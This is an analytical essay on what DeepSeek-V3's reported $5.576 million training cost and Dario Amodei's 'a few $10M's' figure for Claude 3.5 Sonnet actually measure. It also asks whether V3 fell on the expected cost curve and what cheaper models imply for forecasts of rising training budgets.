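# DeepSeek-V3's $6 Million Training Cost and Dario Amodei's Reply

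## What the two cost figures count and leave out

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text and can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, released it on December 26, 2024, and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. Wide public attention came a month later, after the company released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 builds on V3 by working through a problem step by step before answering. Headlines put the cost at $6 million, and the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%.

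Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, replied on January 29 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's" and described V3 as an expected point on a curve of falling costs, which he guessed were dropping about fourfold a year. People have since compared the two figures in arguments about how much future models will cost and whether US limits on chip exports to China still make sense. The comparison is valid only if both figures measure the same thing.

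### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained V3 in three stages. In pretraining, by far the largest, the model learned to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, in a collection of 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A shorter stage, context extension, then enabled it to handle long documents. Finally, in post-training, DeepSeek used examples and rewards to turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. Companies measure all this work in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.

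The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on that cluster, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or a little under two months of running continuously.

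| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328M |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238M |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010M |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576M |

The total is a final-run cost, meaning the computing cost of the training that produced the released model. DeepSeek recorded the GPU-hours and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 per hour for an H800. Pricing a run this way is common. The 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, also used cloud rental prices, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing in AI, uses a range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour when it estimates other companies' costs. At those rates, V3's hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, so the choice of rent matters, but not enough to bring the total to tens of millions.

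Some readers suspected DeepSeek of understating the hours. Epoch AI tested them against the model's published design soon after R1 came out. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but it uses only 37 billion of them on any one token (a design known as mixture of experts). A standard rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

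Based on the training time DeepSeek reported, the run used about 23% of the theoretical capacity of its 2,048 H800 chips. That rate is unspectacular, and Epoch AI concluded that the reported hours were, if anything, high for such a model. It found no evidence of underreporting. Anyone can verify the model's size, because DeepSeek published the model, but the check also relies on DeepSeek's count of training tokens, which, as Amodei pointed out in a footnote, nobody outside the company can verify.

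Right below the $5.576 million figure, DeepSeek says that it covers "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The company never claimed that this was the total cost of making V3. The phrase "full training" in the abstract may have contributed to the misreading, but the error came mostly from others repeating the number without that qualification.

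### From the final run to the whole company

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who was building open models at the institute Ai2, wrote one of the earliest attempts to say what the number omits, Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He starts with the experiments a company runs on much smaller models before it ties up its best cluster for two months, which he estimates at thousands of runs. He thinks V3's pretraining experiments probably used two to four times the reported amount of computing, which would come to $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's own price. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a measurement, but Lambert had relevant experience, since his own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for a single release, Tülu 3.

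DeepSeek's report describes tests of V3's components with and without a given change, including a comparison of low-precision arithmetic with the more usual kind, but its table of hours has no line for these tests. V3 also inherited a memory-saving technique, multi-head latent attention, from the earlier model V2. DeepSeek reports that it never had to restart the final run from an earlier point, but that doesn't show how many experiments failed beforehand.

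*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three other companies' spending on computing for research and development went to the final training runs of released models. The estimates are 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (text that a model generates for use in training) and models that were never released.

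The estimate for OpenAI covers 2024 and rests partly on press reports. According to these, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training that year, and $1 billion on research computing after spreading the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and doubled the research figure, to reach a total of $5 billion. The reports drew on documents from September that included a projection for the last quarter. The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax are more reliable because they come from documents the companies issued when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, although Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of the final runs.

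If V3's final run accounted for the same share of DeepSeek's research computing costs as these companies' runs did of theirs, $5.576 million would imply a total of roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, because the shares cover a whole year's models at each company and differ by more than a factor of two, and DeepSeek has published no comparable account.

Salaries are another cost. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought that staff could easily cost more than $10 million a year. Gathering and cleaning data also costs money, but neither DeepSeek nor its critics have said how much V3's data cost. The total development cost is everything a company spends to be able to make the model: experiments, failed runs, staff, data and hardware.

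A rental price already includes part of the cost of the hardware. Lambert used a market price of $30,000 for an H100, and Amodei's rough figure of $1 billion for 50,000 mixed chips works out at $20,000 each. At those prices, a cluster of 2,048 chips would cost $41 million to $61 million to buy. Rented out around the clock at $2 per chip per hour, it would bring in about $36 million a year, enough to pay back the chips in one to two years before electricity and other running costs. The $5.576 million therefore includes a share of the hardware cost, in proportion to the two months that the run lasted. It leaves out the capital that a company must commit if it owns its chips, as DeepSeek mostly seems to.

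The largest figures in circulation are for that capital, and come from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, which published them two days after Amodei's essay. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that comprises the H100, the H800 and the H20, a Chinese-market version with less computing power. The report put the servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million. According to a breakdown in *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site heise, the $1.6 billion covers 60,000 chips: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s.

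These results come from SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, not DeepSeek's accounts. Patel and colleagues give a much lower minimum with more confidence, putting hardware spending at "well higher than $500M" over the company's history. Other people's use of the 50,000 figure adds little support, since Amodei took the mix of chips from SemiAnalysis and warned that the report might not be true. Lambert, writing earlier, had seen estimates from 20,000 to 50,000 chips, in A100 equivalents. He guessed that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost around $500 million, with wide error bars because he did not know what it costs to run a business in China.

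The $1.6 billion covers a fleet of chips that High-Flyer and DeepSeek share and use for trading, research, training and answering users' queries. Some readers took it as the true cost of V3, which overstates that cost, whereas the original mistake understated it. The V3 run used 2,048 of the chips. Fifty thousand chips running for a year would supply 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's final run took 2.8 million, about 0.6%. Half of the 60,000 chips are H20s, which are better suited to running models than to training them. Nearly all of the fleet was also still available for other work after V3 was finished. Charging the whole fleet to V3 would leave no hardware cost for R1, V2 or the hedge fund's trading.

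Patel and colleagues compare the $6 million to a single item on a product's bill of materials. Lambert argues that the number would be true at face value if DeepSeek had released its data and code along with the model. By his reasoning, $5.576 million is roughly the cost of repeating the run with every design decision already made and the data ready to load.

### What Amodei disclosed

Amodei's figure is much less detailed. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, which most naturally means about $20 million to $50 million, and declined to give an exact number. He added that it was a mid-sized model that Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier, in early 2024. The developer Simon Willison, quoting the essay on his weblog, wrote that he had not seen these details shared anywhere before. Amodei did not give the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the price per hour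 or the training stages the figure covered, so no one outside Anthropic can recalculate it the way Epoch AI recalculated DeepSeek's.

Amodei's figure for Sonnet probably covers only the final training run. In a footnote, he separates the cost of training a specific model, "which is the $6M" in DeepSeek's case, from the overall cost of research and development, "which is much higher". It would be odd for him to make that distinction for V3 but not for Sonnet, which he mentions a few words away, though he doesn't say what the Sonnet figure covers. Even if both figures cover only the final run, they may use different prices. DeepSeek multiplied its GPU hours by an assumed rental price, whereas Anthropic's figure may reflect what it actually paid.

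Amodei also had a stake in the answer. He runs a competitor to DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls, a case that would have looked weaker if DeepSeek had done something extraordinary with few chips. A low figure for Sonnet makes V3 less surprising. DeepSeek had its own reasons to look frugal, since, as Lambert observes, a company under chip restrictions will naturally want to show how much it can do with little. But unlike Amodei, DeepSeek published the information needed to check its figure.

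Amodei took the $6 million "at face value", though he noted that one could not be completely sure of it. He objected to the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. That objection does not depend on a precise figure for Sonnet, a mid-sized model. The billions pay for staff, research, failed attempts and many models, and Sonnet's cost would have to be more than ten times what he disclosed to come anywhere near them.

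### Models as ingredients

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, people had speculated that Anthropic trained Sonnet on text from Opus 3.5, a stronger model it had never released. If it had, part of Opus 3.5's cost would have belonged in Sonnet's. Amodei denied that any "larger or more expensive model" had been involved, but his word is the only evidence for this, as it is for Sonnet's cost.

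DeepSeek says it used distillation in V3's post-training, which means it trained V3 on the outputs of another model, an early version from the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training, priced at $10,000, can hardly include the cost of making that earlier model, and Lambert lists it among the costs that the headline number leaves out.

How much the earlier R1-series model adds to V3's cost became clearer in September 2025, when DeepSeek first published R1's training cost. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, gives the figure in its supplementary information. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a preliminary version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. With 5,000 GPU-hours for preparing training examples, the total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000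 at the same assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million in January from the details then available. If the earlier model cost a similar amount, it raises V3's cost by a few percent at most. The $294,000 also leaves out DeepSeek's first experiments with the method, which used A100s to train a smaller model.

Patel and colleagues guessed in January that DeepSeek did not disclose how much computing R1 used because the amount would show that it had more chips than its story implied. A run on 512 chips does not support that guess, if DeepSeek's account of the run is accurate.

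Distillation from other companies' models is more contentious. Patel and colleagues thought some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's reply, in the supplement to the Nature paper, concerns V3-Base, the model before post-training. The company says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pretraining. Lambert had already noted that so much ChatGPT output is now on the web that deliberate copying is hard to prove. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled other companies' models.

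A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of these exchanges, around 1%, including requests for Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning and to grade answers. Anthropic attributes this activity to DeepSeek with high confidence, based on account and network data that outsiders cannot inspect. It gives no dates for DeepSeek's activity and does not mention V3, so the accusation is not evidence about how DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024.

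If such evidence turned up, the figure of 2,788,000 GPU-hours would still be correct, but it would measure the computing time used to reach V3's level with help from models that other companies had paid to develop. A company without that help might have to spend more.

### Which figures belong side by side

R1's $294,000 figure was soon taken out of context, as V3's $5.576 million had been. CTV News carried a report that gave it as the cost of training R1 and compared it with the far larger costs of American rivals. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* opened by comparing it with Amodei's forecast that a single model might one day cost $100 billion. But the $294,000 covers only the reasoning stage on top of V3-Base. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* was more careful and added the roughly $6 million for the base model. Together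 the two sums come to about $5.9 million, which is the figure to compare with the final-run cost of training another reasoning model from start to finish.

The table pairs figures of roughly the same scope.

| Measure | DeepSeek | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours of a final run | V3: 2.8 million | Meta's Llama 3 405B: 30.8 million |
| Final-run cost | V3: $5.576M | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: "a few $10M's", if Amodei meant the final run |
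| Research computing in a year | not published | OpenAI, 2024: about $5 billion |
| Company-wide spending | about $500M a year (Lambert's guess) | Anthropic, 2025: $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure alone |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, as reported in Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. It covers a later and much more expensive year than the one Lambert was guessing about.

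The comparison with Llama is the most straightforward of these because both companies published their GPU-hours, the H800 matches the H100 in raw computing power, and it doesn't require assuming a rental price. Meta used eleven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek to train a model that V3 beat on most tests.

If "a few" tens of millions means two to five, Sonnet's final training run cost roughly four to nine times as much as V3's. Comparing V3's $5.576 million with the billions that American companies spend in a year gives a ratio in the hundreds or more. Comparing SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion with Sonnet's tens of millions would instead make DeepSeek the bigger spender, by a factor of at least thirty. Only the first ratio compares one training run with another, though the two runs took place most of a year apart and produced models of unequal ability.

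## Whether DeepSeek-V3 was on the expected cost curve

Training gets cheaper every year, so a model that costs several times less than one from nine months earlier may not be unusual. Amodei argued that this was true of V3. He started from the scaling curve, the relation between what a company spends on training and how capable the model becomes. In his invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%.

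New methods and new chips shift this curve. Amodei calls the size of a shift a "compute multiplier". With a 2x multiplier, a company can train the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60% model for $50 million instead of $100 million. He says leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and occasionally about 10x. As these accumulate, they lower the fixed-capability cost, which is the cost of training a model of a given ability.

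### Eight times cheaper

Amodei assumed that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so by January 2025 a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be about 2x worse than Sonnet on the scaling curve, which halves the expected cost. Combining the fourfold and twofold reductions, he concluded that it would be "totally normal" if V3 had cost about eight times less than American models from a year earlier. He called V3 "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

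The last step requires Sonnet's exact cost, which Amodei withheld. The calculations below, which are not his, divide possible costs for Sonnet by DeepSeek's $5.576 million.

Eight is the top of Amodei's own range, since three to four times, doubled, is six to eight. It also counts the months up to late January 2025, although DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. Elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap between the models at 7 to 10 months. Over that time, a fourfold annual decline comes to

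4^(7/12) ≈ 2.2 to 4^(10/12) ≈ 3.2

or 4.5 to 6.3 times after the doubling for quality.

| If Sonnet cost | Ratio to V3 | Against a trend of 8x | Against a trend of 4.5x to 6.3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20M | 3.6 | V3 cost more than expected | V3 cost more than expected |
| $30M | 5.4 | V3 cost more than expected | on trend |
| $40M | 7.2 | V3 cost slightly more than expected | V3 cost less than expected |
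| $50M | 9.0 | V3 cost less than expected | V3 cost less than expected |

V3 was exactly on trend if Sonnet cost $44.6 million, assuming a cost ratio of 8, or $25 million to $35 million, assuming the 7-to-10-month gap. If Sonnet cost more than that, V3 beat the trend and "on-trend at best" is wrong. "A few $10M's" is consistent with either outcome. If GPU rent were $3 per hour instead of the $2 DeepSeek assumed, the $25 million to $35 million range would rise to between $38 million and $53 million.

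Comparing the number of arithmetic operations used to train Sonnet and V3 would avoid the problem of prices, but Amodei gave no count for Sonnet, and estimates based on his cost figure vary widely. If Anthropic spent $20 million to $50 million on H100s at $2 to $4 an hour and used 30% to 40% of their capacity, Sonnet's training took between 5 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 1.6 to 11 times as many as V3's. Willison (2025) quoted a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick about the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had told Mollick that it took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and also cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That limit hardly narrows the range because it is thirty times V3's total.

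### How much worse V3 was, and than which Sonnet

Amodei introduced the factor of 2 with "let's say" and did not derive it. He called it "quite generous" to V3, so he thought the true gap was wider. On his illustrative curve, halving the spending lowers the share of coding tasks a model solves by about six percentage points.

Amodei's verdict depends even more on the quality gap between the models than on Sonnet's cost. If the two were equally good, V3 would be on trend only if Sonnet had cost between $12 million and $18 million. That is less than "a few $10M's" can reasonably mean, so V3 would have beaten a fourfold trend. If V3 was 4x worse, the range becomes $50 million to $71 million, and Amodei is right at nearly any plausible price for Sonnet.

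DeepSeek's own tests suggest that V3 was close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes it as comparable to both on broad knowledge tests, slightly behind Sonnet on software engineering and ahead of both on competitive programming. V3 trailed them on factual questions in English but led on those in Chinese. However, companies tend to publish scores that suit them. DeepSeek had also used an R1-series model to train V3, which raised V3's scores, particularly on reasoning tasks. Amodei cited unnamed "internal and external evals" on which Sonnet was notably ahead, and singled out real-world coding.

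That praise may concern a different model from the one whose cost he disclosed. Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024)* gives the first, from June 2024, 130 points on its index of general capability, and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024)* gives the update 134. Amodei's dates fit the June version, which came out 15 months after GPT-4. But the October version was current when he wrote in January 2025 that Sonnet "remains much better" at coding. If he meant that one, he combined the cost and age of the older model with the quality of the newer one, and his discount is too large. He doesn't say which version he meant. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train* applied his cost figure to a model released in fall 2024, which fits only the update.

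### Where the fourfold rate comes from

Amodei called 4x a guess. He started from 1.68x a year, which he attributed to a 2020 paper by his team. The number matches Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which reported that the arithmetic needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is a halving every 16 months, or 1.68x a year. This figure concerns image recognition, and because it counts operations, it excludes gains from cheaper chips and better use of them. Hernandez and Brown note that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so hardware, engineering and any acceleration since 2020 would together have to contribute another 2.4x a year to reach 4x.

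*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved every eight to nine months, which is a 2.5x to 2.8x reduction a year. If computing per dollar also improves by about 30% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cost falls 3.3x to 3.7x a year. Amodei's guess of 4x was therefore near the best published evidence when he wrote. But new hardware may have contributed little over the few months between Sonnet and V3, because Nvidia had been selling Hopper chips since 2022.

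Amodei also pointed out that Sonnet outscored the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks 15 months later at about a tenth of the price, which works out to a price drop of 6.3x a year. But prices include a profit margin. R1 cost users $2.20 per million output tokens when OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $60, and Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's markup. A company can also lower the price of running a model by training a smaller one for longer, which makes training more expensive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists this among the reasons raw prices for a fixed ability have fallen by 9x to 900x a year, much faster than efficiency has improved.

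In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these effects. They found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. When they limited the data to open models, to control for competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, the decline was about 3x a year. That figure measures the efficiency of running models, so it supports Amodei's training figure only indirectly.

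### Faster and slower estimates

Several later estimates are well above 4x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at how quickly later models matched an ability that others had already reached, as V3 did. The median was 16x a year, and the author overall expected 20x for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an interval from 2x to 50x. He thought the evidence "pretty shoddy" but consistent with Amodei's figure.

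These estimates are so uncertain because they are based on few models, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute those models used. Ho's example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for twelve months, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, warns against taking such pairs literally. Its main method gives an efficiency improvement of 6x a year.

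Experiments on small models give much lower rates. Dwarkesh Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combined publicly known training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and found a gain of 1.57x a year. Better data contributed 12x over the period and better recipes 3.7x. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, got 1.6x a year from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, and about 2.2x after allowing for better data.

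Scale may explain part of the disagreement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023, well below that of the largest runs, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and a 2022 correction that gave models more text relative to their size. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test data quality or post-training.

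Both changes came before Sonnet and V3, so neither explains why one should have been cheaper than the other. A ten-year average can include large gains that every company was already using by 2024. Further savings that year had to come from other sources, such as better data, sparser models and more efficient use of chips.

Steven Byrnes criticizes Amodei's figure of 4x a year more directly in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Over seven years, that rate would produce a gain of about 16,000x, which he finds implausible. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer total less than 10x, or around 30% a year, and suspects that Amodei counts some engineering work twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, communication delays might reduce the share of their capacity it uses from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore that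 share to 60%, Amodei might record a 1.5x multiplier, although the company has only recovered its former efficiency.

Byrnes says he is no expert in training language models, and part of his objection does not apply to Amodei's claim, which is about cost and explicitly includes hardware. Recovered efficiency is different because it does not make a given model cheaper than it was before. As a useful check in dollars, Byrnes notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and that a program called nanochat matched it seven years later for $73. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, counting improvements in hardware, data and engineering, though GPT-2 is a very small model.

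The next table shows how the choice of rate affects whether V3 beat the trend. It uses Amodei's factor of 2 for quality and a gap of 8.5 months between the models, the middle of his range. V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than the amount in the last column.

| Annual fall | Basis | V3 is exactly on trend if Sonnet cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | nanochat, in dollars | $21M |
| 4x | Amodei's guess | $30M |
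| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | $40M |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess | $57M |
| 16x | MIRI's median | $79M |

At Amodei's own rate, V3 cost 60% of what the trend predicts if Sonnet cost $50 million, and 150% if Sonnet cost $20 million. Within the precision of the inputs, this supports calling V3 "an expected point" on the curve. It does not support "at best", because V3 may have cost less than the trend predicts.

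### How DeepSeek made V3 cheap

New ideas produce the cost trend, so a model can be on trend and still have required them. Amodei called DeepSeek's innovations "genuine and impressive" and named two: how V3 divides its work among experts, and how it handles the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 257 small sub-networks, called experts. One handles every token, and the model selects eight of the other 256 for each token. Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, so it needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional, or dense, model of the same size. The saving at equal quality is much smaller, because a dense model of that size would probably be more capable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues use an estimate of about 2x from earlier research, and Byrnes allows perhaps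 3x for DeepSeek's refined version.

The design is hard to run efficiently because the experts sit on different chips and tokens must travel between them. Epoch AI calculated that just sending tokens to their experts could have taken more than 11 days over the network between servers. With all the other transfers, communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek scheduled the transfers to overlap with arithmetic and steered tokens toward experts on nearby chips. It also had to keep some experts from being overloaded while others sat idle. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mostly on a small adjustment that makes the model less likely to choose a busy expert.

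DeepSeek also cut costs by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that this works on an extremely large model. Lambert, in Interconnects, put the gain at less than 2x because only part of the calculation uses 8-bit numbers.

The key-value cache matters mainly after training. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. V3 compresses these results into a much shorter list of numbers, which saves memory and makes long conversations cheaper to serve. The compression explains little of the $5.576 million training cost, though DeepSeek's tests on V2 suggested that it also performs better than other ways of shrinking the cache.

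Together, DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design and 8-bit arithmetic might have cut training costs by a factor of 4 to 6 at most, compared with a dense model trained in 16 bits. In Amodei's terms, that is two or three medium-sized multipliers. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's design, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these savings Sonnet already had.

V3 looks more surprising beside models whose training hours are public. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3. At Amodei's rate of 4x a year, costs would take about 21 months to fall that far, but V3 came out five months later. Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that this level of ability was "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs"; DeepSeek had used 2,048. V3 looks less exceptional beside Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024. That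 model took about twice as much computing as V3 and performed clearly worse. Over the eight months between the two releases, Amodei's rate would predict a 2.5x saving at equal quality.

Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by about six months in software efficiency. If so, V3 was far ahead of what outsiders could see but close to what Anthropic and OpenAI could already do privately. Amodei knew Anthropic's costs, so he would then have had reason not to be surprised by V3.

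### R1-Zero

Amodei considered R1 much less interesting than V3 and did not mention R1-Zero, the preliminary version of R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* found the omission strange and quoted the ARC Prize team, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, calling R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1".

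The omission does not affect V3's cost, but it weakens the idea of a single steady curve. Ho and a colleague at Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. DeepSeek's reasoning stage cost $294,000, about 5% of V3's final-run cost. Amodei explained such jumps by saying that reinforcement learning for reasoning was at the start of its own scaling curve, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brings huge gains. OpenAI had already shown the approach with o1-preview in September 2024. On the science and mathematics tests, the cost of a given ability fell by much more than a factor of four that year.

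## Whether cheaper models refute forecasts of rising training budgets

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability can fall every year while leading companies spend more and more to train their most capable models. Suppose a company spends $100 million on its best model and multiplies its budget by 2.4 each year, while the cost of matching any given model falls fourfold each year, the rate Amodei assumed. After one year, matching the original model would cost $25 million, and the company would be spending $240 million on its new best model.

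| Year | Cost of matching the original model | Company's budget | What that budget would buy, at year-0 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100M | $100M | $100M |
| 1 | $25M | $240M | $960M |
| 2 | $6.3M | $576M | $9.2B |
| 3 | $1.6M | $1.4B | $88B |

After two years, a competitor could match the original model for about $6 million, while the company would be spending about 90 times as much on a far better one. Amodei's hypothetical curve assumes that ten times the spending lets a model solve another 20% of coding tasks. On that curve, the share of tasks the company's model solves rises by almost 20 percentage points in the first year, about 12 from cheaper training and 8 from the larger budget.

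V3's training cost is therefore compatible with a forecast of billion-dollar training runs, but it doesn't establish that companies would keep raising their budgets.

### The forecasts and the case against them

The 2.4 in the example comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues. They studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when released, counting the energy used in the final training run and hardware depreciation during that run. By this measure, costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0x to 2.9x. The most expensive model in their data was OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, at $40 million. If the trend continued from there, a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

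Amodei's forecasts in 2024 were much steeper. The Decoder reported that he told Ezra Klein that current models cost around $100 million, "plus or minus factor two or three", and that those in training were closer to $1 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, he expected $10 billion or even $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". In a later conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, summarized by the Marketing AI Institute, he put the cost of a training run at about $1 billion, rising to a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. For 2027 he spoke of ambitions to build $100 billion clusters, a figure that covers the machines rather than a single training run.

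The two disclosures gave critics good reason to doubt these forecasts. DeepSeek had come close to the best American models for $5.576 million. Anthropic had trained one of those models for tens of millions of dollars in early 2024, the year Amodei was giving $100 million as the typical cost and $1 billion as the next step. If his estimate of current costs was too high, his forecast of their growth might be too high as well. An economic objection would hold even if his estimate was right. A company that spends $1 billion on a model needs time to earn the money back. If a competitor can match the model within a year for a small fraction of the price, customers will leave, and investors should refuse to pay for the next training run.

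Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, known as timelines, would then be in doubt too. Many people who expect transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, assume that budgets will grow fast. In the example above, budget growth accounts for two-fifths of each year's progress.

One reader of Amodei's essay asked how his figure for the cost of leading models, $10 million to $100 million, could be consistent with projections of $1 trillion or even $10 trillion in revenue for Nvidia. The reader asked whether investors expected spending on such models to grow 100,000-fold. The reader would have guessed 100-fold to 1,000-fold, and suspected that at least one of the numbers was wrong.

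Much of the gap between the cost of a training run and spending on chips arises because a run is charged for only part of the hardware's price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times what they charged to the run. Nvidia earns its revenue when it sells the chips, and the buyer can then use them for experiments, other models and answering users' queries. Many companies are also buying at once. R&D World reported a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion for all AI capital spending from 2026 to 2031, including data centers and power. That averages about $1.3 trillion a year, and the estimate could be right without any single run costing close to that much. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling".

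The Sonnet figure is also weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. Cottier and colleagues started from $40 million for GPT-4, which is within the range Amodei gave for Sonnet, so his disclosure doesn't show that their starting point was too high. (Using cloud rental prices, as DeepSeek did, would roughly double their estimates on average.) Amodei's own "$100 million, plus or minus factor two or three" is consistent with a cost of $40 million for Sonnet, but not $20 million.

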